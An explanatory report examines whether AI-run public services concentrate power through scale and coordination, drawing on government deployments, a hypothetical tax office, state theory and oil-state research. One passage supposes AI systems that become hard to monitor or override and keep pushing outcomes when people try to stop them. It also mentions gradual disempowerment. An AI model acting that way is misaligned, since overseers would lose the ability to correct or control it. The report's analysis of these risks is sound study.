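# Whether AI-run public services concentrate power through scale and coordination

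## What the question asks, and how far governments have gone

In an AI-run public service, AI systems rather than officials handle most cases from start to finish. They read an application, check it against the records, reach a decision and issue the licence, payment or refusal. Several governments began building such services in 2026. The United Arab Emirates set a two-year deadline for running half of its federal government on AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The question is whether such a service gives anyone political or economic power simply by being large, or whether power comes only from the discretion the work allows.

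The size of an existing public service is a poor guide to its power. A national postal service may employ hundreds of thousands of people and call at every address in the country, yet its head has no power over the people it serves, because each letter goes to whoever it is addressed to. A prosecutor's office with a dozen lawyers can ruin lives, because it chooses whom to charge, on what counts and what plea to offer. Even a defendant who wins at trial may by then have lost a job and most of their savings. Size may still matter when a service abuses its position. If the postal service began to open letters, its reach into every household would make the abuse far worse than the same practice in one village post office.

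### The terms

*Power* is the ability to get one's way over others, even when they resist. A benefits officer who can stop a family's payments has power over that family, but the clerk who prints the payment slips does not.

*Concentration of power* is a fall in the number of people who must agree before anyone can use a given power. If closing a hospital once required the consent of a minister and a regional board, and now requires only the minister's, power over hospitals has become more concentrated, even if no hospital ever closes. A ministry can also gain power without any concentration, as when parliament gives it a new tax to collect under the existing checks. The count must include the people who carry out a decision as well as those who sign it, because an order that a thousand inspectors could refuse to follow also depends on their agreement.

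*Scale* is the number of cases or people, or the amount of money, that a service handles. A passport office that issues five million passports a year has ten times the scale of one that issues half a million. *Capacity* is the share of its decisions that a government can carry out. A city that orders a yearly inspection of every restaurant but has enough inspectors for only a third of them has a third of the capacity its rule requires.

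*Discretion* is the room an official or a system has to choose among outcomes the rules allow. For example, a planning officer has discretion if they may grant a permit, refuse it or attach conditions. A *routine task* is one whose correct outcome follows from rules and facts, so that two competent workers would reach the same result. Renewing a driving licence is routine when the holder has paid the fee and passed the eye test. A routine task can still be difficult, such as a pension calculation that fills forty pages. Deciding whether to drop a prosecution is not routine, even though the answer takes one word. Many government transactions look routine. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, cite an estimate of around one billion small transactions a year in the United Kingdom, many of which follow standard rules.

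*Coordination* means making many separate decisions fit one plan, whether the plan comes from the centre or from the workers. For example, customs officers coordinate when they stop the same kind of shipment at every port in the same week, whether because headquarters told them to or because they talk to each other.

### Drafting, sign-off and completion

The "AI services" that governments announce differ greatly in what they leave to officials, and much of the confusion about how far deployment has gone comes from treating them as one category.

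In *drafting*, the AI system prepares material and an official decides. South Korea's On-AI platform writes first drafts of minutes and reports for civil servants, and the government is extending it from 25 central agencies to 47 by the end of the year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“보고서에 회의록 정리까지”…‘AI 동료’에 공직사회 확 달라졌다* (2026). Drafting can also reach work that involves far more discretion than issuing licences. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi Executive Council used an AI meeting platform to analyse proposals before its members met and to prepare their summaries, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). The members still vote themselves, but what they read beforehand surely has some bearing on how they vote.

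In *sign-off*, the AI system reaches a decision and an official approves it before it takes effect. This formally keeps a person in charge of every case, but it depends on having enough people to review the decisions. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

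In *completion*, the AI system finishes the case, and no official sees it unless something goes wrong. A South Korean pilot run by the interior ministry and private platforms comes close to this. A citizen types a request into the Naver or KakaoTalk app, and the assistant issues any of about 100 kinds of official document or books one of some 1,200 public facilities and other services, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026). One user typed "documents for a rental-deposit loan" and received the full set at once. A public service is AI-run, as defined above, only if completion covers most of its cases.

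### Where deployment stands in late 2026

The clear examples of AI completing public services are narrow: certificates, licence renewals and payment matching. The larger claims come mostly from governments and their suppliers.

The Emirati plan is the largest. On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, announced that half of all federal sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years, and described AI as an "executive partner", according to Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026). Most of the experts whom the newspaper quoted in praise of the plan work for companies that sell this kind of software or advice. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November uses softer wording. It aims at "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of government operations, services and procedures, according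 to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A ministry whose officials use a drafting assistant could more easily claim to meet that target than to "run on" AI. The strategy also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, but WAM gives no baseline for checking this.

The Cabinet's other decisions are more concrete. It approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies are to develop and run their agents, with a single gateway for access. It also ordered every federal body to connect its services to Mira, an assistant that is due to open to the public in March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported that Mira's first tasks include issuing and renewing passports and work permits. Renewing a passport is almost purely routine.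 Whether issuing a work permit is also routine depends on how much the rules leave to the judgment of whoever assesses the application.

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has gone further than the federal government. According to WAM, its TAMM platform offers more than 1,150 public and private services to 3.8 million users, "processes 95% of requests using AI" and has completed more than 1.9 million cases through conversational AI. These are the government's own figures. The 95% is close to useless for this report's question, because a request that a chatbot merely sorts into the right queue would count the same as one that an AI system decides. The 1.9 million completed cases are better evidence, and come to about half a case per user over a period that WAM does not state. TAMM's AutoGov feature also renews certain licences and medical appointments before the holder asks.

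The same report describes a July 2026 trade licence renewal that Ajman, a smaller emirate, calls the country's first by agentic AI. The system warns the business that its licence is about to expire, arranges with the municipality to renew the tenancy contract if that is out of date, and then renews the licence. It handles a complete case across two departments, though the case is highly rule-bound. Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had turned 16 of its 21 services into "autonomous" ones in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 are built on a payment reconciliation framework, which suggests that they involve more bookkeeping than judgement.

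South Korea has published fuller figures, which show more modest results. AI Government24 is a pilot that adds a conversational assistant to the state's main services portal. Between 9 March and 20 June 2026 it counted 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries, barely more than one query per user, according to interior ministry figures in Kim's report, *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화"*. About 93% of the queries were keywords, not sentences, and 18.7% of users gave up while waiting for an answer. The assistant made 21.10 million recommendations, of which 11.58 million led to an application, according to Kim's report from the same briefing, *주민등록등본 등 AI로 신청부터 발급까지...연말부터 '대화형 민원서류 발급' 도입*. So in its first months the pilot was mainly a better search box that helped citizens find the form before the ordinary process took over. The ministry planned to have the assistant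 complete applications from December, starting with heavily used documents such as the resident registration certificate, which it would issue after a conversation and an identity check.

A reporter ran a small outside test of the pilot in March for Dong-Ilbo's *“이사할 때 필요한 서류 알려줘” 정부24, AI로 얼마나 편해졌을까* (2026). When asked about moving house, the assistant usefully grouped the change of address with related tasks such as forwarding post. When asked about childbirth, it first asked for the reporter's district, then listed two local services and left out national benefits such as the parental allowance. A button meant to read answers aloud produced an error message. Leaving out a benefit costs a family money even though no one has refused them anything, so a complaints procedure that starts from a refusal would not catch it.

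South Korea's science ministry is to launch a separate public AI service on 15 December, with a chatbot that helps with taxes and certificates, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*. The interior ministry intends to join its assistants in a single window from 2027 and has promised ethical standards and impact assessments for public AI, as reported by Park (2026) in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, legislators criticised the interior ministry's response to a 17 August data leak at Government24, the portal underneath the AI pilot, according to Edaily's *2500만 국민 쓰는 정부24 정보 유출…행안위 국감 "공지 딱 30일만" 질타* (2026). The criticism concerned the portal and not the pilot.

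The United States federal government uses many AI tools, but few of them complete a case on their own. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that an official inventory published in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI across federal agencies. In a survey it also reports, 15% of federal technology executives said they were already using agentic AI and 53% said they were exploring or piloting it. ServiceNow, which sells such software, sponsored the survey. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, uses agents from the software company Salesforce to process requests in three of its offices, including the one that hears appeals. A Salesforce executive said the agents will not pay out funds or make final decisions, which would mean they do not complete cases on their own. In July, the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract with Salesforce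 worth up to $1.6 billion, under which agents will route cases and verify benefits.

The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, plans to automate a million work hours a year after losing nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. That is roughly the working time of 500 full-time employees. The order of events matters more than the number, since an agency that automates because it has already lost staff has fewer people left to check the results.

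Virginia used agentic AI to scan its regulatory documents, cut permit processing times by nearly 80% and found more than $1.4 billion in annual savings, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS. As described, the AI system read regulations but did not decide permits. Boston's chief information officer uses an agent built by the AI company Anthropic to analyse city data and inform policy, which also supports decisions rather than making them. PYMNTS also reports that more than half of federal agencies plan agentic pilots, while fewer than a third have an oversight framework for them and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching an agent off.

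The most regular outside scrutiny of American deployments comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In March it warned that staff cuts had left the IRS with fewer people able to develop and support AI tools, and that the agency had no plan to fill the gap, according to ExecutiveGov. The GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes oversight of government AI among its priorities, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. The GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use to slow markedly over eight to ten months as suppliers' introductory discounts run out, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Agencies may therefore decline to pay for completion at scale even if it is technically possible.

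Automated public services have already caused serious harm without AI agents. The Independent Media Institute describes two older cases. In the Netherlands, the tax administration used a self-learning system that wrongly penalised thousands of families, some of whom fell into financial ruin. In 2016, Arkansas automated its assessments of home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and vulnerable patients abruptly lost support. An error in either system could take away a household's income or care, though both systems were far smaller than a national postal service.

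### An invented tax office

Real services differ in too many ways to show what each mechanism contributes, so a simple hypothetical case is useful. A national tax office has 20 million filers and 5,000 auditors, each of whom completes 40 audits a year, or roughly one every five or six working days. The office therefore carries out 200,000 audits a year, which reaches 1% of filers.

The office's scale is the 20 million returns it handles, of which it can audit 1%. Checking a return's arithmetic and comparing its wages with the employer's records are routine. Most of the office's discretion lies in choosing whom to audit, since the law allows it to audit anyone, and in the decisions auditors make during an audit, such as whether to treat a missing receipt as carelessness or fraud. Coordination would mean, for example, that auditors in different towns all chose to audit restaurants in the same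 spring, or donors to one political party.

AI could enter this office by any of the three routes: drafting an auditor's letters, proposing an assessment for the auditor to sign, or running the audit and sending the bill. Sign-off can easily become completion in practice as the number of audits grows. If AI systems prepared ten times as many audits, or 2 million, each auditor would have 400 a year to approve, nearly two every working day. If they prepared one for every filer, each auditor would have 4,000 a year, or about 18 a day, with less than half an hour for each. The law could still require a signature on every assessment, but by then the signature would mean little.

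### Two possible holders of the power

If an office like this did concentrate power, the people who direct its AI systems could gain it. They might be a minister, the head of the agency or a supplier, depending on who has *control of the model*, meaning the ability to set an AI system's training, instructions, data or access. In the United States, it also depends on how far the president controls the agencies. A director who can change which filers face an audit by rewriting one instruction no longer needs 5,000 auditors to cooperate.

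The other possibility is that the AI systems hold the power and no person can overrule them. Wuttke and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously even if the AI isn't hostile. They treat giving public tasks to AI as a form of delegation, in which a principal relies on an agent whose work it cannot fully observe. Earlier research on delegation between organisations found that an agent who knows much more than its principal can become hard to monitor or override. An agency that has let its experts go may also be unable to take the work back. Wuttke and colleagues' own data are about public opinion instead. In their survey experiment in Britain, descriptions of efficient AI services raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control.

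People can also depend on a system without being ruled by it, as a town depends on its water pumps, which have no aims of their own. AI systems would hold power in the sense used here only if they pushed outcomes in some direction of their own and kept doing so when people tried to stop them. Establishing that takes different evidence from establishing who writes the instructions, and reducing one danger may increase the other. If the tax office's systems carried out every instruction exactly, they would hold no power themselves, but their director would have more power than any predecessor who had to persuade the auditors.

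## Whether size gives a government political or economic power

Theorists of the state disagree about what a government gains by growing. Public choice economists explain officials' behavior by self-interest, and see growth as something officials want and citizens have reason to fear. Sociologists who follow Michael Mann hold that a government can reach into every home and still do only what voters, courts and business allow. AI-run services could let a government do much more without a matching rise in staff, so it matters which view is closer to the truth.

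### Size as a source of power

William Niskanen, an American economist and former budget official, made the best-known case about single agencies in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that the head of an agency seeks the largest budget the legislature will grant, because a bigger budget brings more pay, staff and standing. The agency usually has no competitor and knows far better than the legislature what its work costs, so it can make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

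Suppose a legislature values the year's first food-safety inspection at £150, and values further inspections £1 less for every thousand already carried out. Each inspection costs £100. The legislature should buy 50,000, because any more would cost more than they are worth. The agency offers 100,000 inspections for £10 million, or none at all. The legislature gains £1.25 million on the first 50,000 and loses the same amount on the rest, so it is no worse off if it accepts, and the agency ends up twice as large as it should be.

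The agency's power over the legislature here comes from its monopoly and its hidden costs, and its size is a result of them. Suppose AI then cuts the cost of an inspection to £10 and the legislature does not find out. The legislature has no use for more than 150,000 inspections, which are worth £11.25 million to it in total and would cost the agency £1.5 million. The agency could be left with £9.75 million a year to spend as it liked. Publishing the true cost of each inspection would remove most of that power and hardly shrink the service.

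Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied similar reasoning to whole governments in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that a government takes as much revenue as its permitted taxes can yield, and that elections restrain it only weakly. Economists usually recommend taxing a broad range of things at low rates, because narrow taxes push people into wasteful avoidance. Brennan and Buchanan instead saw merit in a constitution that exempts some things from tax, because a government that maximizes revenue will not keep rates low. By the same reasoning, an AI system that finds every undeclared pound makes taxation fairer but also raises the maximum a government can collect, without anyone having voted for the increase.

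But revenue gives power only to someone who can decide how to spend it. A pensions minister whose government pays ten million pensions by a fixed formula cannot withhold a payment from a critic, while a president with a small secret fund can buy a newspaper's silence. In both economic models, officials already have some freedom over money, so the models cannot show that size creates that freedom.

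### Size as capacity

In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguished two meanings of state power. *Despotic power* is the range of actions that a state's leaders can take without regular negotiation with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power*, which is close to what capacity means here, is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with anyone in his domain, but he had difficulty reaching people who were out of sight. A modern democratic government can tax wages at source, retrieve a citizen's records at once and enforce its will almost anywhere within the day, but its leaders cannot openly seize a rival's property.

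Mann combined the two kinds of power to get four types of state, which real states only approximate.

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| Strong despotic power | Imperial: Rome, ancient Egypt | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

An AI-run service that has only capacity fits Mann's "bureaucratic" type, which has great organising ability but cannot set its own goals. The invented tax office would still be bureaucratic if AI let it audit every filer under rules that parliament had written. It would move towards the authoritarian type if a minister could also rewrite those rules without consulting anyone. An observer could not tell the two situations apart from the number of audits alone.

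Mann's best evidence that the two kinds of power are separate is their long-run history. Infrastructural power has grown over thousands of years, and industrialisation greatly increased it. Despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend. For example, some Mesopotamian city-states were not despotic in the late fourth millennium BC, while the Soviet Union was despotic in the twentieth century. If infrastructural power led to despotism, the two should have grown together. However, this is a broad historical argument, and Mann deliberately left aside the problem of how to measure despotic power.

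He also suggested that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. A government may get more cooperation from people who have a say in it. That would be some protection against a ruler who wanted both kinds of power, but AI could weaken it, because an AI system that issues fines and payments needs far fewer willing people than the war effort of the 1940s did.

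Mann thought that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, more likely. He described capitalist democracies as strong against such people but weak against dominant groups. Officials decide, often in secret, that a person is ineligible for a benefit or even citizenship, but they could not change the basic rules of society without a powerful movement behind them. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), which applies his concepts to the United States, adds that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime.

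A rough comparison between countries supports Mann's separation. Public spending has recently been well over half of GDP in France, a little under half in Denmark, around a third in China and less than a fifth in Singapore. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks experts to judge how far courts and legislatures restrain each country's executive. The experts rate these restraints as far stronger in Denmark and France than in China, with Singapore in between. The two highest-spending governments are therefore the most restrained of the four, the opposite of what we would expect if spending freed leaders from restraint.

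Four countries can disprove the claim that a big budget is enough to give a government unchecked power, but they can't show that size has no effect. Rich democracies may spend more because their voters want pensions and hospitals, and limits on government power may make people willing to pay taxes. Spending figures also fail to capture much of what a state controls. Most people in Singapore live in flats that a state agency built, and the Chinese state owns many of the country's largest companies and banks. Both arrangements give officials benefits they can grant or withhold.

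### Enforcing every rule

A government might still gain power over people through capacity alone, without any official using discretion. Legislators write many laws expecting officials to pursue only some breaches. They may set a heavy fine for a small offence because few people will pay it, or leave an outdated ban in place because the police ignore it. If AI lets the government pursue every breach, the same law has a very different effect.

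The tax office shows how large the change could be. Suppose that 5% of its 20 million filers, or 1 million people, have committed a minor breach, such as claiming a small expense that is not allowed. If the office audits 1% of filers at random, it penalises 10,000 people. If it audits everyone, it penalises 1 million. A hundred times as many people are fined, even though parliament has changed nothing and no auditor has shown favour or malice. With a fine of £500, the total rises from £5 million to £500 million a year. The average cost of a breach rises from £5 to £500, so a parliament that thought the old average about right would have to cut the fine to £5.

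A real office would probably see a smaller jump. Auditors do not choose filers at random, and if they were twice as likely to find a breach as they would be by chance, they would already catch 20,000 people. Filers would also take more care once they knew everyone would be audited. But the share in breach would have to fall from 5% to 0.05% before the number of penalties returned to 10,000, which is unlikely for rules that people break by mistake.

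Enforcing the law also requires acting on breaches once they are found. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), a paper on AI that could match or exceed people at all decision-making tasks, describes a field trial of a fraud-detection system. The system flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the flags.

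*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) calls the extreme case "perfect enforcement" and argues that American law is poorly prepared for it. The United States has so many criminal statutes and regulations that officials have always had to choose which breaches to pursue. The Supreme Court presumes that judges may not review a decision not to enforce, because agencies must ration scarce resources. If AI removes the scarcity, that reason no longer applies. The Constitution also requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. A president could argue that this clause permits, or even requires, the government to enforce every law fully.

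Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders one AI system to identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and to generate an enforcement action against each of them. Officers then carry out millions of these instructions. Rozenshtein believes the total punishment would go beyond anything Congress intended, because Congress set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to concentrate on serious cases. How much legislators think about enforcement rates must vary from law to law. Whoever sets a parking fine surely knows that most offenders escape, but a parliament that passes a harsh law after a scandal may not consider how often it will be enforced.

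The argument depends on a large increase in capacity, which has precedents in narrow tasks. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, the American military's programme for analysing video, in which 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000. The same hundredfold gain would let the invented tax office audit all filers, instead of 1%, with its existing staff. An audit involves more argument with the person under scrutiny than video analysis does, so the comparison shows only that gains of this size are possible somewhere in government.

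Rozenshtein himself offers a serious counterargument. A system that treats identical breaches identically removes the arbitrary differences that come with human choice, and it may also make fewer mistakes. At a 1% audit rate, 990,000 of the million filers in breach pay nothing, and the other 10,000 can fairly ask why they were penalized when the rest were not. Selective enforcement can also hide malice, because when most people have broken some rule, an official with a grudge can usually find a lawful reason to investigate an enemy. If every breach brought the same penalty, the official would not have that choice.

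The reply is much weaker for a service that has automated only part of its work. Suppose that 15 million of the tax office's filers have simple returns and 5 million have complicated ones, with breaches equally common in both groups. The office first uses AI to audit every simple return, and still audits only 1% of the complicated ones. It then penalises 750,000 people with simple returns and 2,500 with complicated ones. There are three times as many people with simple returns, but they receive 300 times as many penalties because the office automated the easiest work first, even though no one chose to target them.

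Bullock and colleagues describe a similar case in the United States, where the IRS audits a high share of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, and especially Black single mothers. They attribute this partly to an IRS system that opens and runs these audits automatically, because the returns are simple enough for fixed rules. They expect more capable AI to narrow the gap in audit rates by ignoring trivial discrepancies and handling the complicated returns of the rich. This prediction about future systems also depends on whether a government chooses to use them to audit the rich.

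Full enforcement might also lead legislators to repair bad laws. In 2022 American regulators required Tesla to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers routinely do the same at empty junctions, and police officers use their judgment about whom to stop. Bullock and colleagues call full compliance draconian if imposed on human drivers, but they see a benefit in automated enforcement because it exposes laws that work only when officials are lenient. Legislators are more likely to repair a law when the people it affects can vote. They would listen to a million taxpayers fined £500 each, but the visa holders in Rozenshtein's example cannot vote.

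A service can therefore gain power by growing, even when nobody uses discretion, because the government now enforces its rules on 990,000 people who used to escape them. Whether power also becomes more concentrated depends on who may waive the penalties. When auditors were scarce, some leniency was unavoidable. Once they are no longer scarce, someone has to choose to be lenient, and Rozenshtein's wider concern is that the president would make that choice. A minister who could cancel the fines of one region or profession could offer each person in it a favour worth £500.

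### The state as buyer and employer

*Economic power* is the ability to get one's way by giving or withholding money, work or goods. Size affects economic power more directly than political power. If ten regions each buy 100,000 doses of a vaccine, the manufacturer can refuse any one of them and keep most of its sales. If a single ministry buys all million doses, the manufacturer would lose all of those sales by refusing, so the ministry can bargain for a lower price than any region could alone.

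How the ministry can use that power depends on its discretion. If the law requires it to buy from the cheapest qualified bidder on published terms, it can do little more than push down the price. If it may choose a supplier for any reason, it can also demand that the manufacturer sack a troublesome director or stop giving money to an opposition party. A village council with the same freedom could make the same demand, but manufacturers would ignore it. Size and discretion therefore strengthen each other in purchasing, and limiting either one reduces the danger.

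The state has a similar hold over the people it pays. Mann observed that the modern state directly provides most people's subsistence through jobs, pensions and family allowances. Employees have much more reason to keep quiet if their jobs depend on a minister's goodwill than if they have secure tenure. An AI-run service weakens this hold in one respect, because the government has fewer employees whose jobs it can threaten.

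However, employees also have power over the state, and automation removes that too. If the tax office's 5,000 auditors go on strike, the audits stop, so the government must negotiate with them over pay and perhaps over policy. The government would not have to negotiate if AI systems ran the audits, because a strike would no longer stop them.

Some writers extend this reasoning to the whole population, and call the result the "intelligence curse". A modern state gets most of its money from people who work and spend, so it gains when they are healthy, educated and free to start companies, and has reason to listen when they complain. If AI comes to do most of the economy's work, the state could live on taxes from a few companies that own the AI systems. It would then have less reason to pay for schools, and citizens would have less to bargain with. Others make a related argument, known as gradual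 disempowerment, that people could lose influence over culture and politics in the same way.

An AI-run public service would produce only a small part of this effect. If the tax office replaced all 5,000 of its auditors with AI, the government would need fewer workers but would still depend on 20 million filers for its money. That dependence would fall only if AI replaced workers in the rest of the economy, which could happen whether or not the government used AI itself. Automating public services would matter more if the government already had a source of money other than its citizens' work, because it could then use AI to manage without their labour as well.

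### The evidence from oil states

The intelligence curse draws on research into the *resource curse*, the idea that natural wealth harms a country's government or economy. An oil state, like the imagined AI state, can earn a large income with little work from most of its citizens. Political scientists have argued about the effects for decades. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds good evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps set off violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

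By Ross's count, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy between 1960 and 2008. He also cites a review that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Other minerals are not consistently linked with weaker democracy. Some studies conclude that oil makes existing democracies more stable, while others find no stabilising effect. The research therefore gives more support to the fear that AI income would entrench autocracies than to the fear that it would topple democracies.

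Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the whole pattern. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), they found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy. In the published version (2011), they object mainly that earlier studies compared different countries over fairly short periods, even though countries differ in many lasting ways besides oil. A country with a long history of despotism might have stayed despotic without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data that go back as far as 1800.

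In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. They found no strong sign of a curse between 1800 and the 1970s, but from about 1980 oil clearly held back democracy. Countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Most of the years in the long data set provide little evidence about oil's effect, because no country produced even $100 per person before 1918.

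Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo read the histories of 53 resource-reliant states. Most of these states had become somewhat more democratic over time, and Haber and Menaldo classed 45 of them as helped or unaffected by their resources. But they didn't compare these states with countries without oil, which had become democratic much faster over the same period.

Causation might also run backwards, with dictators pumping more oil because they need the money. Ross answers that bad government tends to drive oil companies away. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do, so reverse causation should make the curse look weaker than it is. The exchange favours the view that the curse is real for autocracies after 1980, but Ross is a party to the dispute, and almost all the evidence is observational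 rather than experimental.

The timing of this change is the most useful finding for the intelligence curse. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers directly. Oil seems to have protected rulers only once they controlled the income from it. If private companies keep most of the profit from AI, governments could be in the same position as oil states before the 1970s. If a government captured the profit through taxes or ownership, the experience of oil states since then would be a better guide.

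The United Arab Emirates has announced the largest plan so far for AI in government, but it was an autocracy with large oil revenues long before it had any AI systems. So the intelligence curse would change less there than in a country like Denmark, which depends on taxes from its citizens' work.

### Capacity relative to society

If budgets and reach alone don't determine whether size gives a government power, the balance between the state and the rest of society may. Bullock and colleagues take this idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe a "narrow corridor" in which free societies live. The corridor lies between the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to suppress society. A country stays in the corridor only while the state and the groups outside it, such as unions, newspapers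 and companies, keep pace with each other.

This explains how Denmark can have a large government and a free people. The Danish state is very capable, but its citizens are also well organised, and each has grown stronger alongside the other. It also explains why the same technology can have opposite effects in different places. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment strengthened the public against autocratic rulers by making mass protest more likely and harder to put down. Industrial workers had that power partly because they could halt production by refusing to work.

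AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments could use it to watch and predict what citizens do far more closely than any police force can. Citizens and companies could use it to create financial structures too complex for tax offices to follow, or to generate more activity than officials can examine. Bullock and colleagues compare this to an arms race and cite digital payments as an earlier example. Electronic payments made ordinary transactions easier for governments to trace, while cryptocurrencies created new ways to launder money.

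Mann's history of writing suggests that states rarely keep such advantages to themselves. In Mesopotamia, writing began inside the state, where scribes in temple storehouses used it to record who owned and owed what, and it later supported despotic empires. Once simpler alphabets and parchment became common, traders and village priests used writing too, and it helped societies that rivalled those empires. However, this change took well over a thousand years, so people living early in that period benefited little from it.

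The corridor is hard to measure. There is no agreed unit for the strength of a society, so people can end up inferring that a country had the right balance only because it remained free. Bullock and colleagues are also writing about AI far more capable than the systems that now renew licences. Still, their argument implies that judging whether an AI-run service has shifted power requires evidence of how citizens' ability to contest its decisions has changed, rather than the usual figures on cases handled or staff replaced.

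Whether size gives a tax office power could depend on a single rule about when filers must pay a disputed penalty. Suppose AI audits produce 1 million penalties a year, and AI assistants help half of those filers to appeal. Tribunals with human judges can hear 20,000 cases a year, so they would need 25 years to clear one year's appeals. If filers do not have to pay until a tribunal rules, the office can collect little from anyone who objects, and its ability to audit everyone is much less useful than it seemed. If they must pay first and wait for a refund, the right to appeal is nearly useless, and the office prevails over almost all of them.

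## How the discretion of human officials creates power and limits it

The 5,000 auditors in the invented tax office are too few to check every return, and they also make choices that no minister sees. Those choices give the auditors power over filers. They also limit ministers' power, because a minister who wants to harm certain filers has to find auditors willing to do it.

### Small choices at the counter

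The American political scientist Michael Lipsky called officials who deal directly with the public *street-level bureaucrats*. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers have more cases than they have time for, and rules that are often vague or contradictory. They cope by inventing shortcuts, and these shortcuts and their decisions together become the policy that people actually experience. For example, a law might promise emergency housing to families "in urgent need". If a housing officer in one town treats an eviction notice as urgent, while her counterpart in the next town waits until the bailiffs arrive, the two towns have different housing policies under the same law.

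*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis worried about what officials do with this freedom. His *Discretionary Justice* (1969), as quoted in Goldsmith and Yang's *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), defines discretion as an official's freedom to choose among possible courses of "action and inaction" within the effective limits of their authority. The word "effective" makes this definition broader than the one used so far, because it includes choices that the rules forbid but nobody prevents. Inaction matters because it leaves little trace. A police officer who lets one driver off with a warning and arrests the next has made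 two decisions, but usually only the arrest comes before a judge. Davis wanted to keep discretion but narrow it with rules where possible, and he wanted officials to publish their reasons and have someone else check their decisions.

The same freedom also lets officials obstruct a leader. If a minister orders audits of donors to the opposition, an auditor can refuse, delay the audits, tell a journalist, or apply the order only to donors whose returns look suspicious anyway. Refusing and leaking usually break the rules, so they are not strictly discretion, and even a clerk whose work is entirely routine can do either.

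In 1972, officials used their discretion to block a request from Richard Nixon's White House. Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, who agreed that he should do nothing. Walters then locked the list in his safe.

### Weber on who controls the apparatus

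The German sociologist Max Weber doubted that officials would obstruct anyone for long. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he argued that a trained bureaucracy readily works for whoever gains control of it. An invader only has to replace the top officials, because the rest carry on much as before. France had changed regimes several times since Napoleon but kept essentially the same administration.

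Weber's explanation was partly practical and partly moral. Each official does one specialised piece of a larger task and depends on the organisation for a living, so a single official cannot redirect the work or easily leave it. In a 1919 lecture, Weber also described the honour of the civil servant as the ability to carry out an order he thinks wrong as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. But Weber doubted that ministers were firmly in charge, because he thought they were often amateurs facing experts who kept their knowledge secret.

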